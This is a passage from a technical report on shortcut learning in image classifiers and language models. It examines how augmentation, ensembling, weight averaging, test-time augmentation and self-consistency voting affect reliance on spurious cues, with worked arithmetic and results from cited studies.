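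It is debatable whether these are shortcuts in this report's sense. The test shows that a few frequencies are enough for recognition, but not that the network depends on them when it has the whole image. It also counts only correct detections, so a filter that made every picture look like wire mesh would pass the test for the class "window screen". Some of the patterns may also be core features, as a zebra's stripes arguably are. Far more classes passed the test with CCT than with the ResNet-50, which had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, yet CCT scored 57.7% on corrupted photographs and the ResNet-50 scored 48.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequency shortcuts do little harm as long as the network learns other features as well.

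They didn't compare training recipes, so their study doesn't show whether modern recipes increase such shortcuts. Gavrikov and Keuper found a hint that they might. The newer recipes in their collection mostly improved recognition from high frequencies alone, with little change for low frequencies, and they worry that frequency shortcuts explain part of the gain. However, they note that the gains appear on many datasets, which are unlikely to all contain the same shortcuts. The effect is small in any case, since even the network that was best at using high frequencies recognised only 9% of images from them.

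### Weakening a cue without breaking its link to the label

A small controlled study helps to explain why some augmentations reduce reliance on a cue and others don't. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint artificial texture over photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and the researchers varied how often a photograph's texture matched its label. They then tested the networks on images whose texture belonged to a different class from the object.

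When the texture matched the label in 10% of the training images, which is chance level, the networks followed the texture in 7% of the test images. When it matched in 75% of the training images, they followed it in 75% of the test images. In another condition, the researchers degraded the training images but kept the texture perfectly matched to the label. The networks then followed the texture in 98% of the test images, because it still predicted the label despite the degradation.

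This fits the older results on real photographs reasonably well. Colour distortion randomises an object's colour regardless of its label, so colour no longer predicts the label. Training on stylised images does the same to texture and produces the largest rise in shape bias. Cropping leaves texture as predictive as before but makes outlines less reliable. Mixup and CutMix make cues fainter or remove parts of them, but any cue that remains is still paired with its label. They may well make a network less dependent on any one cue, but there is little reason to expect them to stop it using a shortcut present throughout the training data.

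The benefit of breaking the link was also short-lived. Park and colleagues took the networks that had learned to ignore the texture and trained them further on images in which it strongly predicted the label. After one epoch the networks followed the texture in 83% of the test images, and after 48 epochs in all of them. The artificial texture was an unusually easy cue, so networks may learn real shortcuts more slowly. But a competitor who fine-tunes a carefully trained network on data with a strong shortcut can't rely on the original training recipe to prevent the network from learning it.

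## Ensembling: which shortcuts cancel and which survive

Averaging the predictions of several networks is one of the most dependable ways to raise a score. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained ten ResNet-34s on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. The networks had an average test accuracy of 71.7%, and their ensemble reached 76.9%. Averaging can dilute a shortcut that only a few networks use, but it can't remove one that they all use. The effect of ensembling on robustness therefore depends largely on how much the networks' shortcuts overlap.

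### The arithmetic of averaging

An ensemble of $M$ networks predicts $F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m(x)$. Suppose a researcher changes an input from $x$ to $x'$, for example by erasing a hospital's mark from a scan. Then

$$F(x') - F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[f_m(x') - f_m(x)\right].$$

Removing a cue changes the ensemble's output by the average of the changes in its members' outputs, however complicated the networks are. If all the members' outputs change by the same amount, the ensemble's does too, but if only one in five changes, the ensemble's changes by a fifth as much.

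Suppose five models each score an input as $c + 2s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is a shortcut. Each feature equals $+1$ when it points to the right class and $-1$ when it points to the wrong one, and a positive score means a right answer. On ordinary inputs, every model and the ensemble score 3. If all five models share one shortcut and it reverses, each scores $1 - 2 = -1$. The ensemble also scores $-1$, so averaging does not correct the error.

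Now give each model its own shortcut, $s_1$ to $s_5$. The ensemble's score becomes

$$F = c + \tfrac{2}{5}(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5).$$

Reversing one shortcut lowers the ensemble's score from 3 to 2.2. The model that uses that shortcut is now wrong, but the ensemble stays right until the fourth reversal, when its score falls from 0.6 to $-0.2$. Together, the shortcuts still carry twice the weight of the core feature. The ensemble depends less on each shortcut than a single model does, but it depends on five instead of one, so an auditor has more to find. A test that removes one cue at a time could make this ensemble look nearly free of shortcuts.

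Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcuts fail and whether they fail together. If each reverses independently 20% of the time, a single model is wrong on 20% of inputs and the ensemble on only 0.7%. If each reverses 90% of the time, the ensemble is wrong on 92%, slightly more than a single model. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a new hospital may have a different scanner, markings and patients, so several shortcuts could fail together.

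### Members that learn different evidence

Networks with the same architecture and training data can still learn different features. Allen-Zhu and Li explain this with the same setup that Li and colleagues use in their theory of augmentation. In it, each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify the class, and a network's random starting weights determine which one it learns. Suppose 80% of a class's images contain both features, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. Whichever feature the network learns then classifies 90% of the training images correctly. The network memorises the other 10% from incidental noise, so it reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but 90% on new ones.

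Each network is equally likely to learn either feature, so a moderate number of networks will almost certainly cover both. Allen-Zhu and Li call these features "views" of a class and prove the result for a type of two-layer network. In their theorem, the ensemble's error is at most about a fiftieth of a single network's.

Their experiments rule out the simpler explanation that ensembles do better because they are bigger. When they trained ten ResNet-34s jointly, as one large model that summed their outputs, its accuracy was 68.9%, lower than a single network's. They also trained networks on only one-eighth of the channels in an intermediate layer's output. For one architecture, this lowered single-network accuracy from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Apparently the ensemble's members could make up for much of what each lacked.

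The paper's main example is a car, whose views are its headlights, wheels and windows. As with the theory of augmentation, a view could just as well be a shortcut. About half of the networks would then learn the shortcut, and the ensemble would use it alongside the genuine feature. This would look like an improvement on an in-distribution test.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, argue that collecting shortcuts can help even after they stop working. In their example, three kinds of animal differ in shape, which is the core feature. In the training images, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One network uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. A test image then shows a brown dog on grass:

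| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two networks gives the right answer even though each is wrong, because their shortcuts favour different wrong classes while the core feature favours the correct class in both.

The theory behind the example is based on counting features. Suppose each network learns two core features and three shortcuts, with no overlap between the networks. Out of distribution, each shortcut becomes random with probability $p$, so it points to any particular wrong class with probability $p/3$. In a single network, the shortcuts clearly outweigh the core features only when all three point to the same wrong class. In the ensemble, which has four core features and six shortcuts, at least five shortcuts must point to the same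 wrong class. At $p = 0.5$, the chance of this for a particular wrong class is 0.46% for the single network and 0.07% for the ensemble.

More generally, let each of two networks learn $n_v$ core features and $n_s$ shortcuts, of which they share $n_{so}$. Lin and colleagues show that the ensemble's accuracy out of distribution rises with

$$\frac{2\left[(1-p)\,n_s + n_v\right]}{\sqrt{2n_s + 2n_{so}}}.$$

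The numerator reflects the correct class's average lead, and the denominator reflects how much the shortcuts make that lead vary. The expression is $\sqrt{2}$ times its single-network value if the networks share no shortcuts, and equal to that value if they share all of them.

Lin and colleagues tested ensembling on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in training. With $p = 0.70$, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% on the shifted test, and their average scored 78.6%. Under a more severe shift, $p = 0.90$, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and their average scored 29.3%, a much smaller gain. In a version with a single coloured patch, both networks learned the same shortcut and averaging them helped little.

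A dataset with 32 interchangeable patches is about as favourable to ensembles as a dataset can be. There is also older evidence from ordinary photographs that ensemble members rely on different features. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest set of pixels that kept a network at least 99% confident in its answer when all other pixels were masked. On CIFAR-10, these sets averaged less than 5% of the image and looked meaningless to people. With 95% of the pixels hidden, people could name the right class for only 19% of images.

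Sets of pixels selected for one network rarely worked for others. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the test images correctly from the 5% of pixels selected for it. Given the same pixels, a second ResNet-18 scored 25.8%, and two other architectures scored 29.2% and 27.5%. Ensembles needed larger sets of pixels than their members to reach the same confidence. Averaging five ResNet-18s also raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% on ordinary images and from 75.1% to 77.0% on corrupted ones.

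Carter and colleagues think that an ensemble needs more pixels because the pixels have to activate several independent detectors at once, and they take this to mean that the ensemble relies less on meaningless patterns. But some of the increase comes from the averaging itself. If a few pixels make one member confident and leave four uncertain, the average will usually fall short of 99% confidence. A larger set of pixels also isn't necessarily better, since it could consist of five meaningless patterns. And when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only such pixels, the networks did almost as well as on full images, even if another architecture had chosen the pixels. The patterns were therefore real regularities in the dataset that any of the networks could have learned.

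### When every member learns the same shortcut

Allen-Zhu and Li describe the features in their theory as "symmetric", meaning that only chance favours one over another. But many shortcuts are easier to learn than the core feature, in which case the random seed may not affect which feature a model learns.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied which features networks use when the features differ in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in five bands needs four. When simple and complex features each predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest one.

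Shah and colleagues also found this with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Networks relied only on the digit, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their predictions, even though the photographs were almost fully predictive too. In some of the synthetic datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary test data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

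When one feature was simpler than the others, all the ensemble members learned it, so averaging them didn't help. When the features were equally simple, different members learned different ones and the ensemble improved. This largely reconciles Shah and colleagues with Allen-Zhu and Li, because their theories describe different datasets. It also fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks over-rely on whichever feature is more available in the input, since availability is a property of the data that all the members are trained on.

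A larger experiment on several kinds of images gave similar results. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s on data in which several cues all predicted the label perfectly. The cues were colour, orientation, size and shape for drawings of simple objects, age, ethnicity and gender for one set of faces, and an oval face and pale skin for another. They then tested each network on images in which the cues disagreed, and recorded which cue it followed best. With ordinary training, all 100 networks followed colour on the drawings, ethnicity on the first set of faces and pale skin on the second.

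Their remedy, DiffDiv, makes the members disagree on purpose. A diffusion model, which is a type of image generator, learns the training data and produces some images with new combinations of cues, such as a familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour. During training, the ensemble gets an additional reward when its members give different answers on these images. The researchers tried five versions of the reward. This table shows the version that moved the most members away from the easy cue in each dataset:

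| Dataset | Easy cue | Members that switched to another cue | Average accuracy of members, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | Colour | 11% | 100% → 79% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 23% | 92% → 82% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 9% | 86% → 65% |

Most members kept the easy cue even under pressure to disagree, so an equal vote among them would probably still follow it. The members also became much less accurate on data like the training set. A competitor whose rank depends on such data has little reason to accept lower accuracy.

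The set-up is extreme because the cues always agreed in training. Real data usually contain some exceptions, such as a landbird photographed over water, which give a network a reason to learn the core feature as well. Still, 100 networks trained in the same way may all rely on the same shortcut if it is the easiest cue to learn, and adding more of them does little to correct it.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

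Competitors can also average the weights of several networks and use the result as a single network. People often call such an average a "model soup" when the networks are fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained one. For two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the two methods compute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[f_{\theta_1}(x) + f_{\theta_2}(x)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2}(x).$$

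Weight averaging needs only one network's computation for each prediction. It generally requires networks that started from the same pretrained weights, because the same position in two independently trained networks can hold unrelated features.

Averaging weights and averaging predictions can give different answers because networks aren't linear in their weights, and weight averaging has often done better out of distribution. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which the first stage selects features and the second turns them into class scores. A feature that both networks use appears twice in the sum of their first stages and twice in the sum of their second stages. Multiplying these sums gives it a weight of 4, compared with 1 for a feature that only one network uses. Averaging predictions instead gives weights of 2 and 1.

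Weight averaging favours whatever the networks have in common. Suppose two networks share a core feature and each has its own shortcut. If both shortcuts reverse, averaging predictions gives a score proportional to $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, while averaging weights gives $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$, which is correct. If the networks instead share the shortcut and have separate core features, weight averaging does worse than averaging predictions. This simplified model gives no reason to expect weight averaging to remove a shortcut that was already in the pretrained network or that every fine-tuned version has learned.

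The best-known test cases use CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text. WiSE-FT, a method introduced by Wortsman and colleagues, averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues compare accuracies on ImageNet and on five shifted versions of it, which include sketches, other renditions and objects in unusual positions:

| Network | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
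|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of the two sets of weights | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Same, with Mixup and label smoothing during fine-tuning | 81.6% | 64.9% |

The averaged network does better on the shifted images than either original network, without losing accuracy on ImageNet. It also correctly classifies many images that both originals get wrong, such as the brown dog. Attribution maps suggest that the two original networks use different parts of the image and that the averaged network uses more of them.

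The last row of the table shows how ensembling interacts with training recipes. Fine-tuning made CLIP overconfident. On one of the shifted test sets, it was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. An overconfident network dominates an average, and so do its shortcuts. Mixup and label smoothing reduce confidence, which makes the two networks contribute more equally. Both techniques also improved the fine-tuned network, so Lin and colleagues checked whether that explained the ensemble's gain. Scaling down the ordinary fine-tuned network's weights before averaging achieved nearly as much, which supports their explanation that the gain comes from reducing overconfidence.

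### Do the gains carry over to other hospitals?

Medical images are a more realistic test because researchers can train an ensemble on one collection and test it on another. These studies measure accuracy, not feature reliance, so they can show whether an ensemble stays accurate on a new collection but not which shortcuts it uses. None of the ensembles below was a competition entry; the ensemble that won a melanoma contest appears later, with other medical competition models.

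He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *An optimized EfficientNetB7 deep learning model*, fine-tuned nine networks to tell cancerous from normal lung tissue and combined them in three ways. Every network and every ensemble had an AUC of 1.000 on the internal test. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On 691 images from a separate collection, the ensembles' AUCs fell to between 0.800 and 0.807.

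He and colleagues conclude that ensembling brought no significant improvement, because the ensembles' F1 scores (0.883 to 0.889) didn't exceed that of EfficientNetB7 (0.891), the network they judged best. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer diagnoses that are correct. It is a poor guide here, since 540 of the 691 images show cancer and a model that always answered "cancer" would score 0.877. EfficientNetB7's AUC was only 0.749, so the ensembles ranked the images noticeably better. The comparison also favored EfficientNetB7 because the researchers used the external images to choose it as the best of the nine networks.

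The ensembles still lost about 0.2 of AUC on the new images. He and colleagues attribute the loss to correlated errors, since all nine networks started from ImageNet weights and were trained on the same images. Shared shortcuts would produce such errors, but the study didn't identify any. The perfect internal scores may also be inflated, because the training collection contains flipped and rotated copies of the same pictures, and a random split can put copies of one picture on both sides of the split.

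Hsieh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, had much more data. They trained nine networks on X-rays from one US source and, for each disease, averaged the three that did best on validation images. These are the mean AUCs:

| Test set | Baseline network | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.844 | 0.858 | 0.014 |
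| CheXpert, another US collection | 0.632 | 0.650 | 0.018 |
| ChestX-Det10, from China | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.012 |

The ensemble's gain carried over almost intact to the external sets. The single network that did best on the internal test did slightly worse than the baseline on both external sets, so averaging was safer than picking that network. But performance fell by about 0.2 on data from another source, more than ten times the ensemble's gain. Part of that drop probably comes from different disease definitions rather than shortcuts.

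Results for individual diseases show how an ensemble inherits its members' weaknesses. On the Chinese X-rays, the ensemble's AUC for nodules was 0.617, below the baseline's 0.653. The other four networks Hsieh and colleagues tested there all scored 0.61 or lower on nodules. On CheXpert, the ensemble's AUC for fluid around the lungs was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing.

Mean scores can also hide a benefit of ensembling in rare cases. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Automated L3 Skeletal Muscle Segmentation for the Evaluation of Sarcopenia*, trained five networks to outline muscles on CT scans and tested them on 50 patients with advanced liver disease, many of whom had abdomens distorted by fluid. Mean overlap with a radiologist's outline, where 1 is perfect, was 0.937 for both the ensemble and the best single network. But the worst result was 0.822 for the ensemble, compared with 0.720 for the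 single network. Averaging the networks' predictions can help most when one network makes an error that the others don't, and such errors may be too rare to affect the mean. The worst result depends on one patient, though, and all the patients came from one hospital, so this is only modest evidence.

In these studies, the members had the same or heavily overlapping training data. In an older study, *Inter-database validation of a deep learning approach for automatic sleep scoring*, Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2021) instead trained a separate network on each of six collections of overnight recordings to identify sleep stages. Agreement with human scorers, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.80 on recordings from a network's own collection and 0.54 on those from other collections. A majority vote of networks trained on other collections reached 0.62.

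That vote recovered about 30% of the loss, far more than the chest X-ray ensemble did. However, kappa and AUC aren't comparable, and the sleep ensemble had learned from more recordings than any of its members, which would help even if none of them relied on shortcuts. Still, networks trained on data from different clinics are less likely to all rely on a quirk of one clinic's equipment. Competitors usually can't build such an ensemble from an organiser's data alone if it all comes from one source.

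### Unequal gains across groups

If averaging helps where members disagree, it should help some groups of people more than others. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024), using ensembles of ten networks on two face datasets and one chest X-ray dataset. The ensembles always performed better than their average member, but in several tasks they also widened the gaps between groups.

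The clearest case was a task in which networks sorted faces into two age groups. Ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but it also widened the gap between men and women in positive prediction rate by 2.2 points and in true positive rate by 1.7 points. The true positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. False positives fell for both, but more for women. In some other tasks the gaps narrowed. On the X-rays, both the gain from ensembling and its effects on the gaps were small.

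Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to how much the members' predictions differ within each group. For each image, they compare the logarithm of the ensemble's probability for the right answer with the average of its members' logarithms:

$$\text{diversity} = \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log p_m.$$

Average diversity is zero when all the ensemble members agree and grows as they diverge. It differed widely between groups on tasks with unequal gains, but only slightly on tasks with equal gains.

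An experiment with pictures of clothes supports the view that differences in predictive diversity cause the unequal benefit of ensembling. Each input was two pictures stacked together. In one group they were two different shirts or two different T-shirts, and in the other they were the same picture twice. Networks could use either picture in the first group, so their predictions varied more. Ensembling improved results for that group and hardly changed them for the second. In a further version, Schweighofer and colleagues gradually replaced noise with a second picture, and the unequal benefit grew along with the difference in diversity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's terms, the group with more views of its class gains more.

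According to Schweighofer and colleagues, a 2023 study by Ko and colleagues found that deep ensembles had only positive effects on subgroups. That study mostly compared the classes on which networks did best and worst, and measured changes in accuracy rather than using standard fairness measures. Its finding is compatible with the less favourable results above, since every group can become more accurate while the gap between groups grows.

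The unfairness was also fairly easy to reduce. Schweighofer and colleagues set a separate decision threshold for each group, a standard method that leaves the networks unchanged. It worked particularly well for ensembles because their probabilities matched actual outcomes more closely than those of single networks. In the age task, it brought the gap between men and women back to the level of the individual networks, and the ensemble's accuracy rose slightly. The method requires knowing each person's group, which a hospital may not record or be allowed to use.

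## Averaging at test time: altered copies of an image and repeated answers

An ensemble can reduce the effect of a shortcut because its members may have learned different ones. Test-time augmentation uses a single network, which applies the same weights and learned shortcuts to every altered copy of an image. Averaging over the copies removes the network's reliance on a cue only if the alterations disturb that cue. Majority voting over a language model's repeated answers works similarly, except that the question usually stays the same.

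### Which cues the average cancels

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a skin lesion as $f(x) = s + 2m$, where $s$ is the lesion's shape and $m$ is the side of the picture on which a clinic places its marker. Each equals $+1$ if it points to cancer and $-1$ if it points to a harmless mole, and a positive score means "cancer". Mirroring the photograph moves the marker to the other side but leaves the evidence from shape as it was. The average over both copies is

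$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s + 2m) + (s - 2m)\right] = s.$$

A harmless mole with the marker on the "cancer" side wrongly scores $-1 + 2 = +1$ on the original photograph, but averaging gives the correct score of $-1$. If the classifier also uses a colour cue $c$, such as the tint of the clinic's camera, both copies contain it, so the average is $s + c$.

Real networks don't add up cues so neatly, but a similar split works for any of them. Writing $\bar{x}$ for the mirrored image,

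$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(x) + f(\bar{x})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(x) - f(\bar{x})\right].$$

The first part is the TTA prediction. The second part changes sign when the image is mirrored, so averaging removes it. A network that responds to a marker on either side keeps its shortcut, because mirroring moves the marker without removing it. Averaging would also cancel the contribution of a core feature that depends on side, such as a heart on the right of a chest X-ray.

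Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can cancel the effect of a shortcut, but it doesn't change the network's weights. If a clinic later runs the network on single images to save time, the full effect returns.

### Which predictions change

Researchers had reported gains from TTA for years. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020), Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues looked closely at which predictions it changes. Their standard version makes 30 copies of each image by combining two flips, five crops and three zoom levels (none, 4% and 10%). Averaging predictions over these copies raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.8% to 76.9% and a ResNet-18's from 69.4% to 71.0%. But a little over a third of the labels that TTA changed for the ResNet-18 ended up wrong.

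Many of the new errors come from the crops, which give small and off-centre objects more influence. The prediction for a photograph labelled "palace" changes to "dome", and in a picture with two labelled objects the average tends to favour the smaller one. Some of these predictions, such as "dome" for a palace that has one, count as errors only because ImageNet accepts a single label. Crops and zooms also make the network confuse similar classes. For example, a close-up of an Egyptian cat emphasises its fur, and the network classifies it as a tabby.

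On Flowers-102, a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, TTA raised accuracy most for roses and lowered it most for bougainvilleas. Shanmugam and colleagues think that crops preserve the petal texture that distinguishes roses but often cut out the white stamen that distinguishes bougainvilleas. They inferred this from examples and did not test it by removing either cue. Their explanation fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that training on random crops shifts networks from shape towards texture. Natural variation within a class may also matter. A ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, but TTA helped only with the primulas, which vary less in texture, scale and colour.

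To fix this, Shanmugam and colleagues replaced the plain average with a weighted one. They learned a weight for each alteration, or for each combination of alteration and class, from labelled images not used in the final test. On Flowers-102, the small network MobileNetV2 scored 90.3% without TTA, 90.5% with the plain average and 92.6% with learned weights. On ImageNet, with only about 25 labelled images per class to learn from, the ResNet-50 did no better with learned weights (76.8%) than with the plain average. The ImageNet weights excluded the copies with 10% zoom, which supports the idea that zooming makes the model confuse similar classes.

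Learned weights can also bring a shortcut back. Suppose the clinic's marker gives the right answer for 95% of the labelled images and the lesion's shape for 85%. The original classifier follows the marker and scores 95%. Averaging over the mirrored copy, the only alteration that cancels this shortcut, lowers the score to 85%. A method that fits weights to these images would therefore give the mirrored copy very little weight, and a competitor who checks whether mirroring helps would drop it.

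### Losses on small medical images

A much less favourable result comes from Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, who tested TTA on three sets of medical images from the MedMNIST collection. They show colon tissue (PathMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST), all at only 28 by 28 pixels. Medeiros trained four kinds of model on unaltered images, then averaged each model's predictions over 1 to 100 copies with random flips, small rotations, crops, blur and changes of brightness and contrast. These are the accuracies in per cent without TTA and with 50 copies:

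| Model | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3 → 46.0 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 74.7 → 67.1 |
| Two-layer network | 50.4 → 49.9 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 79.5 → 70.7 |
| Small CNN | 88.1 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 94.5 → 79.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 55.4 | 74.2 → 75.8 | 95.7 → 85.7 |

Test-time augmentation lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases, although three of those losses were below one point. The only gain was for the ResNet-18 on skin lesions.

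Medeiros blames a mismatch between the altered images and batch normalisation, a step inside both CNNs that rescales each internal signal $a$ to $(a - \mu)/\sigma$. Each network estimates the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ during training and stores them. Altered images produce signals with a different mean and spread, so the stored values rescale them wrongly, and later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

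This is probably only part of the explanation, because the two simpler models have no batch normalisation and still lost 8 to 9 points on blood cells. Medeiros also tried re-estimating the stored values from altered images. With ten copies plus the original, this reduced the ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3, but it increased the loss on colon tissue, where the losses were largest. The more general problem is that the models were not trained on altered images. At this resolution, even a 15-degree rotation changes a large share of the pixels.

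A theorem helps to reconcile these losses with the earlier gains. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, shows that when error is measured as squared distance from the right answer $y$,

$$(y - F)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y - f_k)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - F)^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction for copy $k$ and $F$ is their average. The last term measures how much the copies disagree and can't be negative, so averaging is at least as good as using a typical copy. But it may be worse than using the clean image. If the clean image gives an error of 0.1 and four altered copies each give an error of 0.5 in the same direction, the average is off by 0.42. That beats a typical copy but is about four times as far off as the clean image alone.

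The MedMNIST results follow this pattern. Medeiros writes in the introduction that accuracy falls steadily as the number of copies grows, but in the detailed results, the CNNs' accuracy rises. The altered copies were poor inputs. Replacing the clean image with one of them lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on colon tissue by up to 43 points, and averaging over more copies recovered part of the loss.

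Shanmugam and colleagues had better copies because their ImageNet networks had trained on the same alterations, flips and crops, as Kimura recommends. Their images were also mostly larger. In a second experiment, they averaged over 128 copies that included many alterations absent from training. The ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet still rose slightly, from 75.5% to 75.9%, but a CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, fell from 74.4% to 73.4%. This suggests unfamiliar alterations do more harm to small images. Training one network with and without augmentation at several resolutions would show how much each factor matters.

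An alteration that gives low accuracy alone can still help if its errors offset those of another. In *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* (Kimura and Bondell, 2024), a small network trained on 50 handwritten digits scored 62.1% on the original test images and about 47% on images rotated 20 degrees in either direction. Averaging predictions for the original and one rotated copy gave about 60%, while including both rotated copies gave 62.5%. The gain over the original is well within the variation between runs, so the experiment mainly shows that adding both rotations gives higher accuracy than adding only one.

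### Voting over repeated answers

Users of language models often sample several answers to the same question and return the most common one, a method called self-consistency. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, so its reasoning may differ each time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a Kaggle mathematics contest, notes that self-consistency is also the standard approach in competition mathematics.

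Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a single sample is right 60% of the time, a vote of five 68% and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the two probabilities are swapped, the figures become 40%, 32% and 2%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the limiting case, in which the more probable answer always wins. The right answer can win without a majority if the errors are scattered. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that 20% of the samples can be enough if the wrong answers all differ.

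The paper on the Kaggle contest expresses the cost of shared errors as a number of effective votes,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight samples are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than 3.3. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use a different strategy for each attempt, but the paper reports that this didn't work.

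Like TTA on images, voting can raise the average while harming many individual cases, because a few large gains can outweigh many losses. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 difficult science questions from two small, older models. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered its chance of being right on 65.7% of them.

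Some of this harm occurs without a strong shared error. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) used five samples per question, and in 80–90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer appeared no more than twice. The small models in that study gave such varied answers that a wrong one could win almost by chance. More samples would make such chance wins rarer, but they would also make a wrong answer more likely to win when it is the one the model is most likely to give.

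Reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found this in all ten comparisons of Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching the mode leaves the weights unchanged. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51%. But with reasoning on, the share of questions that the model usually got wrong also fell by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall benefit from voting changed little.

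Agreement between samples is weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a science question, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. A vote can also do worse than a single answer. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a Gemini model scored 78.5% with one call and 77.4% with a vote of three, because the runs tended to misread the same scenes in the same way.

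### Misleading and altered questions

A cue in the question is present each time the model answers, just as the camera's tint is present in both copies of the photograph. *MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts with a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer must be C". Voting can remove the hint's effect when it sways only a few of the sampled answers, but when it sways most of them, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be the final one. To cancel the hint as mirroring cancels the marker, a user would have to vary it so that it pointed to each option equally often.

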